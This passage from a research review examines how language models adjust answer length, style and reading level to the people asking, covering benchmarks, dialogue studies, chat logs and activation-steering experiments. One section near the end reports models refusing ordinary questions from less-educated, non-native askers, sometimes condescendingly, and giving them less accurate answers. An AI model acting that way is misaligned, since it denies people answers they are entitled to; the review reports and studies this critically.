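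Manrique and colleagues conclude that models over-elaborate, most visibly on easy questions. Their scores support this more directly for wording than for length. They also found that models with longer answers tended to have higher correctness scores (rank correlation 0.78). The scoring gives credit for each correct claim that matches the reference, so an answer that makes more claims has more chances to get credit.

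The difference in length is much clearer in *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which contains 413 questions about US law. Practising attorneys wrote reference answers averaging 536 words. Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 researched the same questions with web and case-law search.

| Answers from | Mean words | Compared with attorneys | Fully correct |
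|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 536 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 2,320 | 4.3 times | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 990 | 1.8 times | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | about 350 | 0.7 times | 12.6% |

Only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the attorneys. Drozdov and colleagues read the answers to the benchmark's public sample of five questions and found that most of the models' extra length came from adding section headings, working through each element of a statute even when nobody disputed it, and reciting background that the question did not require. The attorneys stated the conclusion and the authorities that support it.

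The models' tendency to avoid leaving things out would make some sense under this benchmark's grading, because an answer counts as fully correct only if it meets every criterion, about nine per question, and all its citations check out. Longer answers were more often fully correct across the 13 models, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Drozdov and colleagues attribute this to more capable models happening to write more. They point to GPT-5.5, which had the second-highest accuracy with one of the shortest average answers.

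## Dialogue experiments and chat logs: how closely models and people match their partners

A Stack Overflow question may get only one reply, but in a longer conversation each turn gives the partners more of each other's language to match. Researchers have tested how closely models do this by having them take over one side of conversations between people and by analysing logs of real chats. In several of these tests, instruction-tuned models match their partners less closely than base models do, the reverse of the Stack Overflow result.

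### English lessons in a chatroom

Gobara and colleagues also tested their 25 models on the Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus, a collection of English lessons held by text chat. They gave each model the start of a lesson, with every turn labelled "student" or "teacher", and had it write the teacher's first turn after the opening ten. They then compared the readability of the model's turn and of the real teacher's turn with that of the student's last message.

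In one lesson, a student describing summer storms ended with the message "with hail and everything". The teacher replied "Have you guys been mostly unlocked now?" and the November version of GPT-4 replied "Oh wow, that sounds intense!" A reader could tell little from either reply about how good the student's English is.

| Turns from | Reading Ease correlation | Flesch-Kincaid correlation | Length correlation | Mean characters |
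|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 0.157 | 0.192 | 0.288 | 69 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.093 | −0.094 | −0.062 | 113 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.047 | 88 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.162 | −0.129 | 0.100 | 89 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 0.159 | 0.178 | 0.288 | 131 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.022 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 114 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 0.149 | 0.130 | 0.001 | 225 |
| Vicuna 13B | −0.076 | −0.024 | 0.104 | 89 |
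| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.167 | 0.184 | 0.285 | 157 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.300 | 0.357 | 0.388 | 261 |

All of these correlations are far weaker than the best ones on Stack Overflow, and most open models' correlations are near zero. Judging from the scores, there were about 260 lessons, so the 95% interval for the teachers' Reading Ease correlation is 0.04 to 0.27. The interval for the November version of GPT-4 is 0.18 to 0.41, so its lead over the teachers could be due to chance.

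Tuning has a small effect at most. The tuned version has the higher Reading Ease correlation in five of the eight pairs, and the correlation averages 0.06 for tuned models and −0.04 for base models. Only the 7B and 70B Llama 2 pairs differ by clearly more than chance would explain.

Readability formulas are very unstable on short messages, which is one reason for the weak results. An extra syllable lowers Reading Ease by 84.6 divided by the number of words, which is less than one point in a 100-word text but 21 points in a four-word one. "With hail and everything" scores 76 if the software counts three syllables in "everything" and 55 if it counts four. GPT-4's turns are two to four times as long as the teachers', so GPT-4's scores are more reliable, and this alone could raise its correlations.

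The oddest result is SMOG's correlation of 0.622 for base Llama 2 13B. It is higher than any correlation in the Stack Overflow experiment, but it probably depends on about three lessons. The software apparently scores very short texts as zero. Code Llama 7B's turns average 0.012, which is what one turn at SMOG's minimum of 3.1 and about 259 zeros would give. Six models have a correlation of exactly −0.010, which is the value to expect if each model wrote one turn that scored above zero, six or seven students did too, and the model's turn did not reply to any of those students.

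Because so few scores are above zero, the correlation depends mostly on how many of them happen to fall in the same exchange. Suppose six of the 260 student messages and four of a model's replies score above zero, and every score above zero is counted as 1. The correlation is −0.02 if none of the four replies answers one of the six messages, 0.19 if one does, 0.40 if two do and 0.61 if three do. Such coincidences probably explain the SMOG correlations of 0.478 for Mistral 7B and 0.329 for Llama 2 70B.

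A teacher also adjusts to what the student has written throughout the lesson, and perhaps in earlier lessons, so comparing each reply only with the student's last message would miss much of the adjustment even if the scores were reliable.

### Models that take over one side of a conversation

Other researchers avoid readability formulas and count features that work better on short turns. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested 16 models: four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, in base and instruction-tuned versions. The models completed three kinds of conversation:

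- 707 everyday dialogues from DailyDialog, written by learners of English;
- 1,000 dialogues from film scripts;
- 1,000 interviews from the US radio network NPR.

A model read at least the first five turns, then replaced one of the two speakers for the rest of the conversation. The prompt contained an instruction to continue the conversation and labeled each turn with its speaker. Outputs stopped at 40 tokens, or about 30 words.

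The researchers compared each new turn with the partner's previous turn. They had two controls, the turn that the person had originally given at that point and a random turn from elsewhere in the same collection. For length they used

similarity = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two turns. A 10-word reply to a 20-word turn scores 1 − 10/30, or 0.67. Replies of 5 words and 80 words to the same turn both score 0.40, because one is a quarter as long as the turn and the other is four times as long.

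Unlike a rank correlation, this measure can be high for a model that ignores its partner but writes turns of typical length. In DailyDialog, the random turns have an average length similarity of 0.66, nearly as high as the 0.69 for people's real replies.

Function-word similarity is the same formula applied to how often each turn uses nine classes of function words, such as articles and pronouns. The other two measures are the share of words in the reply that were not in the previous turn, and the overlap in proper nouns. The table shows the DailyDialog results, averaged over the eight base and eight tuned models.

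| | Random turns | People | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length similarity | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Function-word similarity | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| New words | 79% | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Overlap in proper nouns | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.0% |

People reuse only slightly more of their partner's words than a random turn would, while models often reuse far more. Models reused significantly more words than people in 38 of the 48 combinations of model and collection (79.2%), including all 24 with a base model but only 14 of the 24 with a tuned one.

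Base models also match function words more closely in the everyday and film dialogues, though not in the interviews. Tuned models, however, repeat proper nouns from the previous turn more often than base models in all three collections, and more often than people in the everyday and film dialogues. In the interviews, where guests and presenters keep naming the same people and places, the overlap in proper nouns is 26% for people, 20% for tuned models and 12% for base models.

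Blevins and colleagues also report that models matched the length of the previous turn significantly better than people in 62.5% of the combinations. This figure is less reliable because their tables give the same 16 length scores, to five decimal places, for the films and the interviews, so at least one set must be a copying error. By the printed scores, all 16 models match length far better than people on the interviews, which would account for more than half of the 30 combinations behind the 62.5%.

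Some of the base models' apparent convergence comes from writing plainly. In one dialogue, a customer says "I will take ten." The person's reply offers to add "some baby's breath", while base Llama 70B asks "Do you want them delivered?" The customer used no quantifier such as "some", so the base model matches the customer more closely by leaving one out. It used fewer quantifiers than people did after 28.6% of turns that contained one and 24.1% of turns that did not, so how often it did this hardly depended on whether its partner had used one.

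Tuned models lose similarity for the opposite reason. The tuned version of Gemma 27B used more conjunctions than the person in 47% of turns, and more than its base version in 59%. When told where the over-the-counter medicine is, the base version replied "Thank you," while the tuned version replied "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?"

But base models do more than copy the latest text. A person's turns resemble their own earlier turns more than their partner's, and on most measures the models' turns also resemble those of the speaker they have replaced. Blevins and colleagues suggest that the models do this because they are trained on whole documents, many by a single author, in which the style stays consistent. They argue that human convergence serves social goals that a model does not have. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) links base models to the priming theory of human dialogue,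 in which hearing a form makes a speaker more likely to use it. The theory predicts convergence towards every variety of a language, whatever its prestige.

### Shared grammar

The measured effect of tuning can reverse when researchers count differently. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Reuse Human Syntax More Than Humans Do*, compared grammatical structures in adjacent turns, using the same kind of data from 16 Llama and Gemma models (eight base models and their tuned versions), with 1,901 matched turns per model. Replies from all eight tuned models shared more structures with the previous turn than the person's reply did, and tuning increased the overlap in every pair.

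But the tuned models' turns also shared more grammatical patterns with unrelated turns from other conversations. Replacing an unrelated turn with the real previous one raised the overlap less for tuned models than for base models. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026), another version of the paper, attributes much of the tuned models' overlap to the amount of structure in their replies. A longer or more elaborate reply contains more grammatical patterns, so it will share more of them with any turn. When the amount of structure was held constant, base models were more likely than tuned models to reuse a pattern their partner had just used.

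### Logs of real conversations with ChatGPT

The people in these dialogues were not talking to a model. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) analyses real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using up to 5,000 in each of eight languages. They come from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs that users agreed to share. The paper compares them with conversations between people from DailyDialog and from a support channel for the Ubuntu operating system.

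The measure asks whether a feature is more likely in a reply when the previous turn contained it:

convergence of B to A = P(B's reply has the feature, given that A's turn has it) − P(B's reply has the feature)

If ChatGPT uses the word "file" in 60% of its replies to messages containing "file" and in 16% of its replies overall, its convergence on that word is 0.44. Because the measure subtracts the speaker's overall rate, using "file" all the time doesn't raise the score. The measure also scores each side separately, unlike the length formula, which gives one score for the pair. For nouns, Blevins averaged the scores of the 100 most frequent, keeping only those with a synonym where possible, so that the speaker had a choice of word.

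| | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT towards its users (English) | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users towards ChatGPT (English) | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| DailyDialog speakers | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| Ubuntu, people asking for help | 0.104 | 0.022 |
| Ubuntu, people giving help | 0.103 | 0.020 |

ChatGPT's noun convergence is three times its users' in English and at least three times in each of the other seven languages. It ranges from 0.360 in Turkish to 0.590 in Chinese, while users' ranges from 0.107 to 0.144. Users converge towards ChatGPT about as much as people converge towards each other.

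The Ubuntu channel is the closest human equivalent to asking ChatGPT for technical help, and its helpers' noun convergence is only 0.103. However, reply length probably exaggerates the difference from ChatGPT. The English WildChat sample has about ten times as much text per turn as the Ubuntu sample, and a long reply has more chances to include any given noun.

Suppose that each sentence of a reply has a 20% chance of containing "file" if the user mentioned files and a 1% chance otherwise, and that few users mention them. One-sentence replies then have a convergence of about 0.19. In ten-sentence replies, the chances of at least one "file" rise to 89% and 10%, so the convergence is about 0.80, even though the writer's tendency to use the word is the same. Comparing only replies of similar length would remove this problem.

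Shared subject matter raises the noun scores, as it does the readability correlations on Stack Overflow. But it also raises the noun scores in the Ubuntu conversations, so it cannot easily explain the whole gap between ChatGPT and the human helpers.

Blevins tested no base models, so it is impossible to tell from the logs whether tuning caused ChatGPT's convergence. But the logs do show that, outside an artificial test, deployed chat models can match their partners more closely than people do.

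Models seem to do most of their matching immediately. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) analysed 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, also from WildChat. It compared the function words in each turn with those in the partner's previous turn and in a random turn from another conversation. GPT-4o's adaptation was strong from its first reply and then levelled off. Users adapted to the model gradually, and only in their use of personal pronouns.

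Blevins found no consistent change over the course of a conversation in how strongly each turn responds to the previous one. Of 32 trends for models and users, 10 were significant, and they ran in both directions. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, because they measured how similar the partners had become, and a steady response at every turn can add up to growing similarity. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) found that models' sentence structures became more alike as a conversation went on, but these conversations were between two models.

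If GPT-4o is typical, single-question tests such as the Stack Overflow experiment miss little of a model's stylistic matching, though they would still miss anything the model learns later in the conversation about what the user understands.

### Continuing a human text

Base models are better at keeping to a style when the task is to continue a text. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of contemporary British English texts, ranging from news to romance fiction, and compared each model's continuation with the human author's. Base models received only the text, while tuned models were also told to continue in the same manner and style, because without that instruction they tended to treat the text as a problem to solve, for example by summarising it.

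The comparison uses six dimensions of style that the linguist Douglas Biber derived from 67 grammatical and lexical features. One runs from involved, conversational writing to dense, informational writing. Another separates texts that rely on the reader knowing the situation from texts that spell everything out. On each dimension, the score is

b = average difference between human and model continuations ÷ standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts

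and a model's overall score is the square root of the sum of the six squared values of b. Dividing by the standard error allows for the fact that human authors also change style partway through a text.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B did best in English. It differed from the human continuations about as much as the second halves of the human texts differed from the first halves. Davinci-002, an older base model from OpenAI, also did well. Most models made the texts more informational and explicit. On some texts, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely, and its continuations scored nearly the same on two of the dimensions whatever the original was like.

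Base models don't always have the advantage. Milička and colleagues use GPT-3.5 in completion mode as a stand-in for a base model, although it had some preference training. It did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at 0. In Czech, neither Llama 3.1 nor davinci-002 produced usable text. The best Czech result came from a tuned model, Claude 3 Opus. Its score was near 40, about as far from the human texts as the worst models were in English.

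### Why tuning has opposite effects

On Stack Overflow, instruction tuning helps models track difficulty better in all eight pairs, but in the dialogues it mostly makes them converge less with their partners. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

The choice between rank correlation and pairwise similarity does not explain the difference in results. On Stack Overflow, the mean absolute gap, which compares each question directly with its answer, is also smaller for the tuned version in all eight pairs on all four readability formulas. The length formula from the dialogue study would probably favour tuned models there too. For a question of 1,800 characters, it gives a similarity of 0.48 for an answer of Llama 2 7B's average length and 0.97 for one of Llama-2-chat 7B's. In the English lessons, the Flesch-Kincaid gap is smaller for the tuned version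 in seven of the eight pairs. So readability also favours tuned models in dialogue, if only weakly, whichever measure researchers use.

The format of the test explains part of the conflict. Unlike a Stack Overflow post, a labelled dialogue shows that a reply comes next, and the 40-token limit cuts off longer output. In the English lessons, which also had labels, Llama 2 7B's turns averaged 113 characters, compared with 5,745 for its Stack Overflow answers. Either the model stopped at the end of the turn or the researchers cut its output at the next label.

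The base models' content also improves in dialogue. Llama 2 70B's BERTScore rises from 0.448 on Stack Overflow to 0.653 in the lessons, where the chat version scores 0.658. Dialogue therefore removes most of the base models' disadvantage, which explains why they catch up with tuned models but not why they converge more.

The features that each study measured can explain the rest. Base models stay closer to their partner's style, such as function words and grammatical patterns, while tuned models stay closer to the subject. Tuned models repeat more names, and Eberstadt found that their replies were closer in meaning to the previous turn than the base models' replies in all eight pairs. The results for shared words were mixed. On Stack Overflow, the subject heavily affects readability, so a model that keeps to the subject will give harder-worded answers to harder-worded questions even if it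 writes everything else in the same assistant style.

This is the best-supported explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect because nobody has measured function words in the Stack Overflow answers or readability in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 dialogues. If it is right, tuned models' higher correlations on Stack Overflow are weaker evidence that the models adjust to the asker's level, because much of the improvement could come from answering the question at all and staying on topic.

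The age of the models might also matter, since the Stack Overflow experiment used Llama 2 and Mistral, while the dialogue study used Llama 3 and Gemma 3. However, davinci-002, an older base model, also matched style closely in the continuation test, which counts somewhat against this explanation. To separate the remaining explanations, researchers could run the same pairs of base and tuned models on both forum questions and dialogues, apply every measure to both, and cut all outputs at the end of the first reply.

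## Experiments that change only what the model knows about the asker

Giving a model the same question several times, and changing only the information it gets about the asker, tests whether it adjusts its answers to the asker. If it answers a question about recursion at a grade 7 level for a child and a grade 11 level for a developer, the subject cannot explain the difference. This is a stronger test than correlating questions with answers, which may be similar only because they share a subject.

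The cleanest way to vary only the asker is to tell the model who is asking, though people rarely do this in practice. Rewriting the question in another style is closer to what chatbots normally receive, but it can also change the question's meaning.

### Naming the audience

Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Know Your Audience*, asked four instruction-tuned models 100 science questions. They asked each question once without specifying an audience and 20 times with one specified, such as an 11-year-old or college graduates, and repeated everything four times. They checked whether the Flesch Reading Ease of the answers fell in the range recommended for the specified audience. The table shows average scores for some of the age groups, where higher scores mean easier text.

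| Age in the prompt | Recommended | ChatGPT | GPT-3 | Flan-T5 | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 90–100 | 17.3 | 41.9 | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| 13–15 | 60–70 | 17.0 | 40.8 | 51.6 | 58.7 |
| 18–19 | 30–50 | 17.3 | 34.5 | 53.7 | 60.0 |
| 22–23 | 0–30 | 17.5 | 32.8 | 57.9 | 61.3 |

About 15% of each model's answers were in the recommended range. This figure is weak evidence about adaptation, because a model that never adapts can reach it. ChatGPT's answers had a readability score of about 17 for every audience, which suits college graduates. Nearly all its answers were therefore in range for three of the 20 audiences and none were for the rest, which comes to 15%. GPT-3 did adapt somewhat, writing nine points more simply for an 11-year-old than for someone of 22 or 23, but only 16% of its answers were in range. Flan-T5 and T0 wrote 12 to 14 words per answer, too few for a reliable readability score.

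Rooein and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess the audience from the text, in case the formula had missed something. It scored 0.95 out of 1 at telling answers for kids from answers for adults, but below 0.05 on the finer age and education groups. Both scores are close to what a classifier that had learned nothing would get, although the researchers take the first as a sign of real differences. Only one of the 21 prompts asked for an answer for "kids", so labelling every answer "not for kids" would be right 95.2% of the time, and guessing among 21 audiences 4.8% of the time. The test set was a fifth of all the answers, which suggests it included every audience.

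GPT-4 did better in *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), where it answered "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters who did not know the intended reader picked the right level for about half of the explanations, compared with a third expected from guessing. They judged most explanations to be at high-school level.

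For 40 of the questions, the researchers also collected explanations from the web, and raters placed 79% of these correctly. The comparison probably favors the web explanations. The elementary ones came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and the graduate ones from research papers, so raters could have identified their level from style alone.

Explanations for non-experts may be the hardest to get right. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), participants read explanations of automated plans for a construction task and matched 49.8% of them to the intended reader, but only 36.7% of those written for non-experts.

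### Offering a range of levels

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested whether newer models can write several versions of an answer for the user to choose from. They gave each model an expert's answer to one of 98 scientific questions and asked for five versions, written for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. They then repeated the test with a wider range of readers, from a child to an expert.

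The three measures were jargon (the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones), the number of separate facts, and length. A set of five versions passed on a measure only if that measure rose at all four steps from one version to the next. The table gives the percentage of sets that passed, first for the narrow range and then for the wide one.

| Model | Jargon | Facts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
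| GPT-5.1 | 5, 18 | 32, 51 | 98, 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13, 27 | 14, 36 | 77, 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33, 60 | 43, 46 | 100, 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46, 80 | 33, 41 | 87, 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18, 47 | 24, 37 | 99, 98 |

Five versions in random order would all be in the right order once in 120 times, or 0.8%, so even the 46% pass rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking is well above chance. Panigrahi and August describe a pass rate of 51% as close to chance, but that is true only of a single step.

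Most of the failures come at the later steps. GPT-5.1 increased jargon 95% of the time between the college student and the junior PhD student, but only 28% between the postdoctoral researcher and the senior researcher. The second result is hard to call a mistake, since a senior researcher does not obviously need more jargon than a postdoc. Every model did better on jargon with the wider range. Recent models can therefore separate broad levels when told the audience, whereas ChatGPT could not in the 2023 test, and asking GPT-4 for simple language in the Stack Overflow experiment barely changed the reading level of its answers.

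The models in both *ELI-Why* and this study wrote more for more advanced readers. GPT-4 averaged 4.6 sentences for elementary readers and 8.5 for graduates. But the computer experts in the Freiburg experiments wrote longer answers for people who knew less. Designers of adaptive assistants may also want longer answers for novices. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) instructs an assistant to give novices more detail and step-by-step directions, and to be succinct with experts.

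The questions may explain part of the difference. A graduate who asks why the sky is blue may want the physics as well as the short answer, while a professional with a "list index out of range" error only wants to fix it. A model that always adds material for experts will therefore annoy the professional.

### Mentioning the asker's background

Fuentes and Mueller added a passing remark about the asker's background, such as "For reference, I'm a developer", to each of their 2,000 occupational questions. They tested three small instruction-tuned models, the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and collected 10,000 answers for each description of the asker. They measured reading level as the average of the Flesch-Kincaid grade and the Dale-Chall score, which rises with sentence length and with the share of words that fourth-graders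 would not know.

Fuentes and Mueller also looked inside the models. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. They wrote some sentences typical of experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and some typical of novices, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They recorded the activations at a middle layer and subtracted the averages:

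e = average activation for expert sentences − average activation for novice sentences

The result, e, is a direction from novice to expert. A prompt's expertise score is how far the activation of its last token, h, extends in that direction:

expertise score = (h · e) ÷ length of e

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for experts and (1, 1) for novices. Then e would be (2, 0), and a prompt with an activation of (2.5, 4) would score 2.5. The second number would not affect the score because its average would be the same for both groups.

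The score seems to reflect relevant knowledge. For nearly every occupation, a question scored higher when the asker claimed the relevant profession than when they claimed an unrelated one.

To test whether the direction affects the answers, Fuentes and Mueller changed the activations from h to h + α × e. A positive α raised the reading level of the answers and a negative α lowered it, by an amount that varied with the occupation. In one example, a developer asks what to include in a first pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base). Llama normally began with advice, but with a negative α it first explained what a pull request is.

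This shows that the direction can change the reading level, but not how much it does in ordinary use. The values of α were 5, −5 and −10, so the shifts were five or ten times the difference between the average expert and novice sentence. A remark about the asker may move the activation much less.

### Why age, education and income matter more than race and gender

Answers had a higher reading level for adults than for children, for college graduates than for people who never attended college, and for people with high incomes than for those with low incomes. Reading level hardly changed with race or gender, though Asian users got slightly harder text. Race and gender did change the expertise score. For example, Gemma 2 2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users.

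These changes do not show in the answers, perhaps because the shifts are too small. If it takes a shift several times the difference between experts and novices to change the reading level clearly, a small change in the score would have no visible effect.

What the words imply about reading ability may also matter. "Child" and "never attended college" are evidence of what a person can read, whereas race and gender are very weak evidence of it, and a great deal of text for children is simple. The base versions' reading levels were about equally stable across race and gender, so there was little difference for safety training to remove by teaching the models not to treat these groups differently.

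The effect of income is harder to explain. In most occupations, high-income askers got answers at a higher reading level than low-income askers did, yet Gemma 2 9B gave low-income askers high expertise scores. If the score controlled the reading level, that model's answers to low-income askers should have had the higher reading level. Income probably affects the wording in some other way, perhaps because the models associate poverty with little schooling. Stating an occupation generally reduced the income gap.

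Compared with base models, instruction tuning widened the differences in reading level by age and education, and created a consistent difference by income. Every asker had the same questions, so the topic of the question cannot explain these differences. Answers also stopped at 100 tokens, which limited how much text generated past the end of an answer could distort the scores. But some of the change may come from base models failing to treat the text as a question from the person described. The 100-token limit also means that the experiment covers only the first 75 words or so of each answer, and cannot show whether tuned models adjust length.

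This is better evidence that tuning teaches models to adjust to the asker than the Stack Overflow correlations are. It also shows that models adjust to facts about the asker that have no bearing on what the asker knows, as well as to facts that do.

### Changing the style of the question

Most askers reveal their level only through how they write. In *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations*, Rahman and Lybarger (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite each of 350 medical questions from Reddit in eight styles: four school levels from elementary to graduate, formal, informal, layperson and medical expert. Ten open-weight models answered all the versions. GPT-4o then compared each answer with an expert's answer to the original question and rated it from 1 to 3, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

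The table shows the results for a version of Llama 3 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 model, which had the highest scores on the original questions.

| | Original | Elementary | Layperson | Graduate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.62 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Completeness | 0.50 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Coherence and fluency | 0.71 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
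| Match to the question's style | 0.63 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.14 |

A drop of 0.04 is equivalent to eight answers in every 100 losing one point on the original scale. The drop for expert wording is equivalent to 22 in every 100. All ten models' scores fell more with formal and specialised wording than with simple and informal wording, so the people who write most plainly were not the worst affected in this test.

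The last row measures adaptation most directly. When questions were worded less like ordinary forum posts, the answers did not change enough to match, especially when the questions used expert language. This fits the idea that chat models have a default style. But the judge rated how well each answer's style matched the question's, rather than how much the answers changed, so a model could shift its style noticeably and still lose points.

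The drops in correctness and completeness may partly come from the rewriting. In one example, a 364-word question about a mother whose foot was severed and re-attached became a 96-word question about a mother who "hurt her foot and leg", so a model answering it could not take the actual injury into account. Human checkers rated the meaning as fully preserved in 86.7% of a sample of rewritten questions and partly preserved in 12.5%. There are enough altered questions to produce some of the smaller drops.

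The expert versions have a related problem, because the judge compared every answer with the one written for the original asker, and someone who writes like a doctor may need different content.

The judge is also a weak point. Its ratings correlated at only 0.36 with those of medical students, whose ratings correlated at 0.47 with each other. Coherence falls as much as correctness in the table, although Rahman and Lybarger describe it as relatively stable. Different wording should not make a fluent model incoherent, so the judge may have marked down whole answers on a general impression.

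### Proficiency, spelling and jargon

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (*Lost in Translation*, 2026) separated several aspects of weak English. They took Chinese requests that people had made to chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each into English at set levels of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models.

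The models mirrored weaker content, organisation and vocabulary, but did not copy spelling or grammar mistakes. Simpler vocabulary may help someone who wants an explanation, but it defeats the purpose of asking for a letter to an employer, because people often ask for help so that the letter will be better written than they could manage.

Response quality fell too. Each one-point drop in an aspect of the request, on a four-point scale, was associated with a loss of 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. By comparison, a model ten times larger gains about 0.21 points. Content had one of the largest effects, but at its lowest level the translator had instructions to make the ideas vague or even off-topic, so that part of the loss reflects missing information as well as poor English. Spelling and punctuation mattered about as much, and they are cleaner evidence because they change the request less.

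Models also form social impressions from spelling. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compared these impressions with people's. All the models could give the standard form of the unconventional spellings, so their judgements did not come simply from failing to recognise the words.

The presence or absence of jargon in a question can misrepresent the asker's expertise. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, point out that experts may simplify a question to save time, while novices may borrow technical terms they only half understand. In their study, 40 students typed 1,270 questions into a chatbot and rated their own expertise for each question from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 estimated the ratings with an average error of 0.49 from the text alone and 0.40 when it also had data on typing speed, pauses and corrections.

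These errors are small, but the model could learn how each student usually rated themselves, because it had ten of that student's earlier questions, each with the student's own rating. The best of the older methods compared had an error of 1.16. Always guessing "novice" would have had an error of about 0.95, because just over half of the questions had the lowest rating. Inferring a stranger's expertise from one question is much harder than these small errors suggest.

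### Comprehension against unequal information

A simpler answer can help people understand if the model guesses their level correctly. But a model that guesses wrongly, or leaves out facts while simplifying, may give some people less information than others who ask the same question.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, give the clearest evidence of this risk. They put a short biography of the asker before multiple-choice questions and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. On questions about common misconceptions, all three were less accurate for askers with little education and for non-native speakers of English than with no biography. On school science questions, GPT-4's drop was not significant. A multiple-choice answer has no wording to simplify, so the less educated askers got less accurate answers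 that were no easier to understand.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated, non-native askers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In some refusals, it said the subject seemed beyond the asker's experience, although it answered the same question correctly for others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated askers. They acknowledge that their biographies were caricatured and may have exaggerated the effects. The models are several generations old, so current ones may behave differently.

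More natural cues produce smaller effects. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed real people's earlier conversations with chatbots before questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. In some areas, the probability that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B would answer yes, or the salary they suggested, differed significantly in the statistical sense by gender or ethnicity on more than half of the questions. The average shifts for yes-or-no questions were at most about 0.1 in log odds, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. The earlier conversations also differed in subject, so the way people write may not be the only cause.

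A model can also serve some askers worse than others without guessing anything about them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces much of this unequal service to training data that over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. A model trained on such data may understand other askers less well, and a rule against adapting to the asker would not help them.

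The first Freiburg experiment gives a rough idea of how accurate a guess needs to be. Compared with no ratings, accurate ratings of the layperson's knowledge raised learning by 0.53 marks, and random ones lowered it by 0.19. If a share q of a model's guesses are as useful as accurate ratings and the rest as harmful as random ones, adapting helps on average when

0.53 × q > 0.19 × (1 − q)

which is true when q is above 0.26. The cost of random ratings is uncertain, so the true threshold could be higher or lower, but adapting does not need to be very accurate to help the average asker.

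However, the average does not show who is worse off. The random ratings in the experiment could be wrong for anyone, but a chatbot would repeatedly misjudge the same people. A programmer with twenty years' experience and limited English might get beginner's answers in every conversation. Follow-up questions might not make up for this, since they did not help enough when laypeople were underestimated in the second Freiburg experiment.

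Using simpler words, such as "high blood pressure" for "hypertension", does the reader no harm, but leaving out a side effect might. For every model in Panigrahi and August's test, the version for a college student had fewer facts than the version for a junior PhD student in at least 72% of cases. This suited most users in their study, since 13 of the 16 expected less information at simpler levels. But those users chose the level themselves with a slider and could move it back. If a model guesses the level without saying so, the reader may not know that a fuller answer exists.

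Researchers could measure this drawback by listing the facts that any safe answer to a question must contain, then counting how many appear in the answers given to each kind of asker. They would score the wording separately. If the answers keep the facts and only the wording gets easier, there is little to object to. A model could also state its assumption or ask about the user's background, which would let people correct a wrong guess.

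The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, seems to allow such guesses. Contextual cues, background knowledge or user history can override its weakest defaults, called guidelines, without an explicit request. It also raises the question of whether a request for code calls for a detailed explanation or just code that runs. The wording of a question is a contextual cue, so the rule seems to let a model explain less to someone who writes like a professional.

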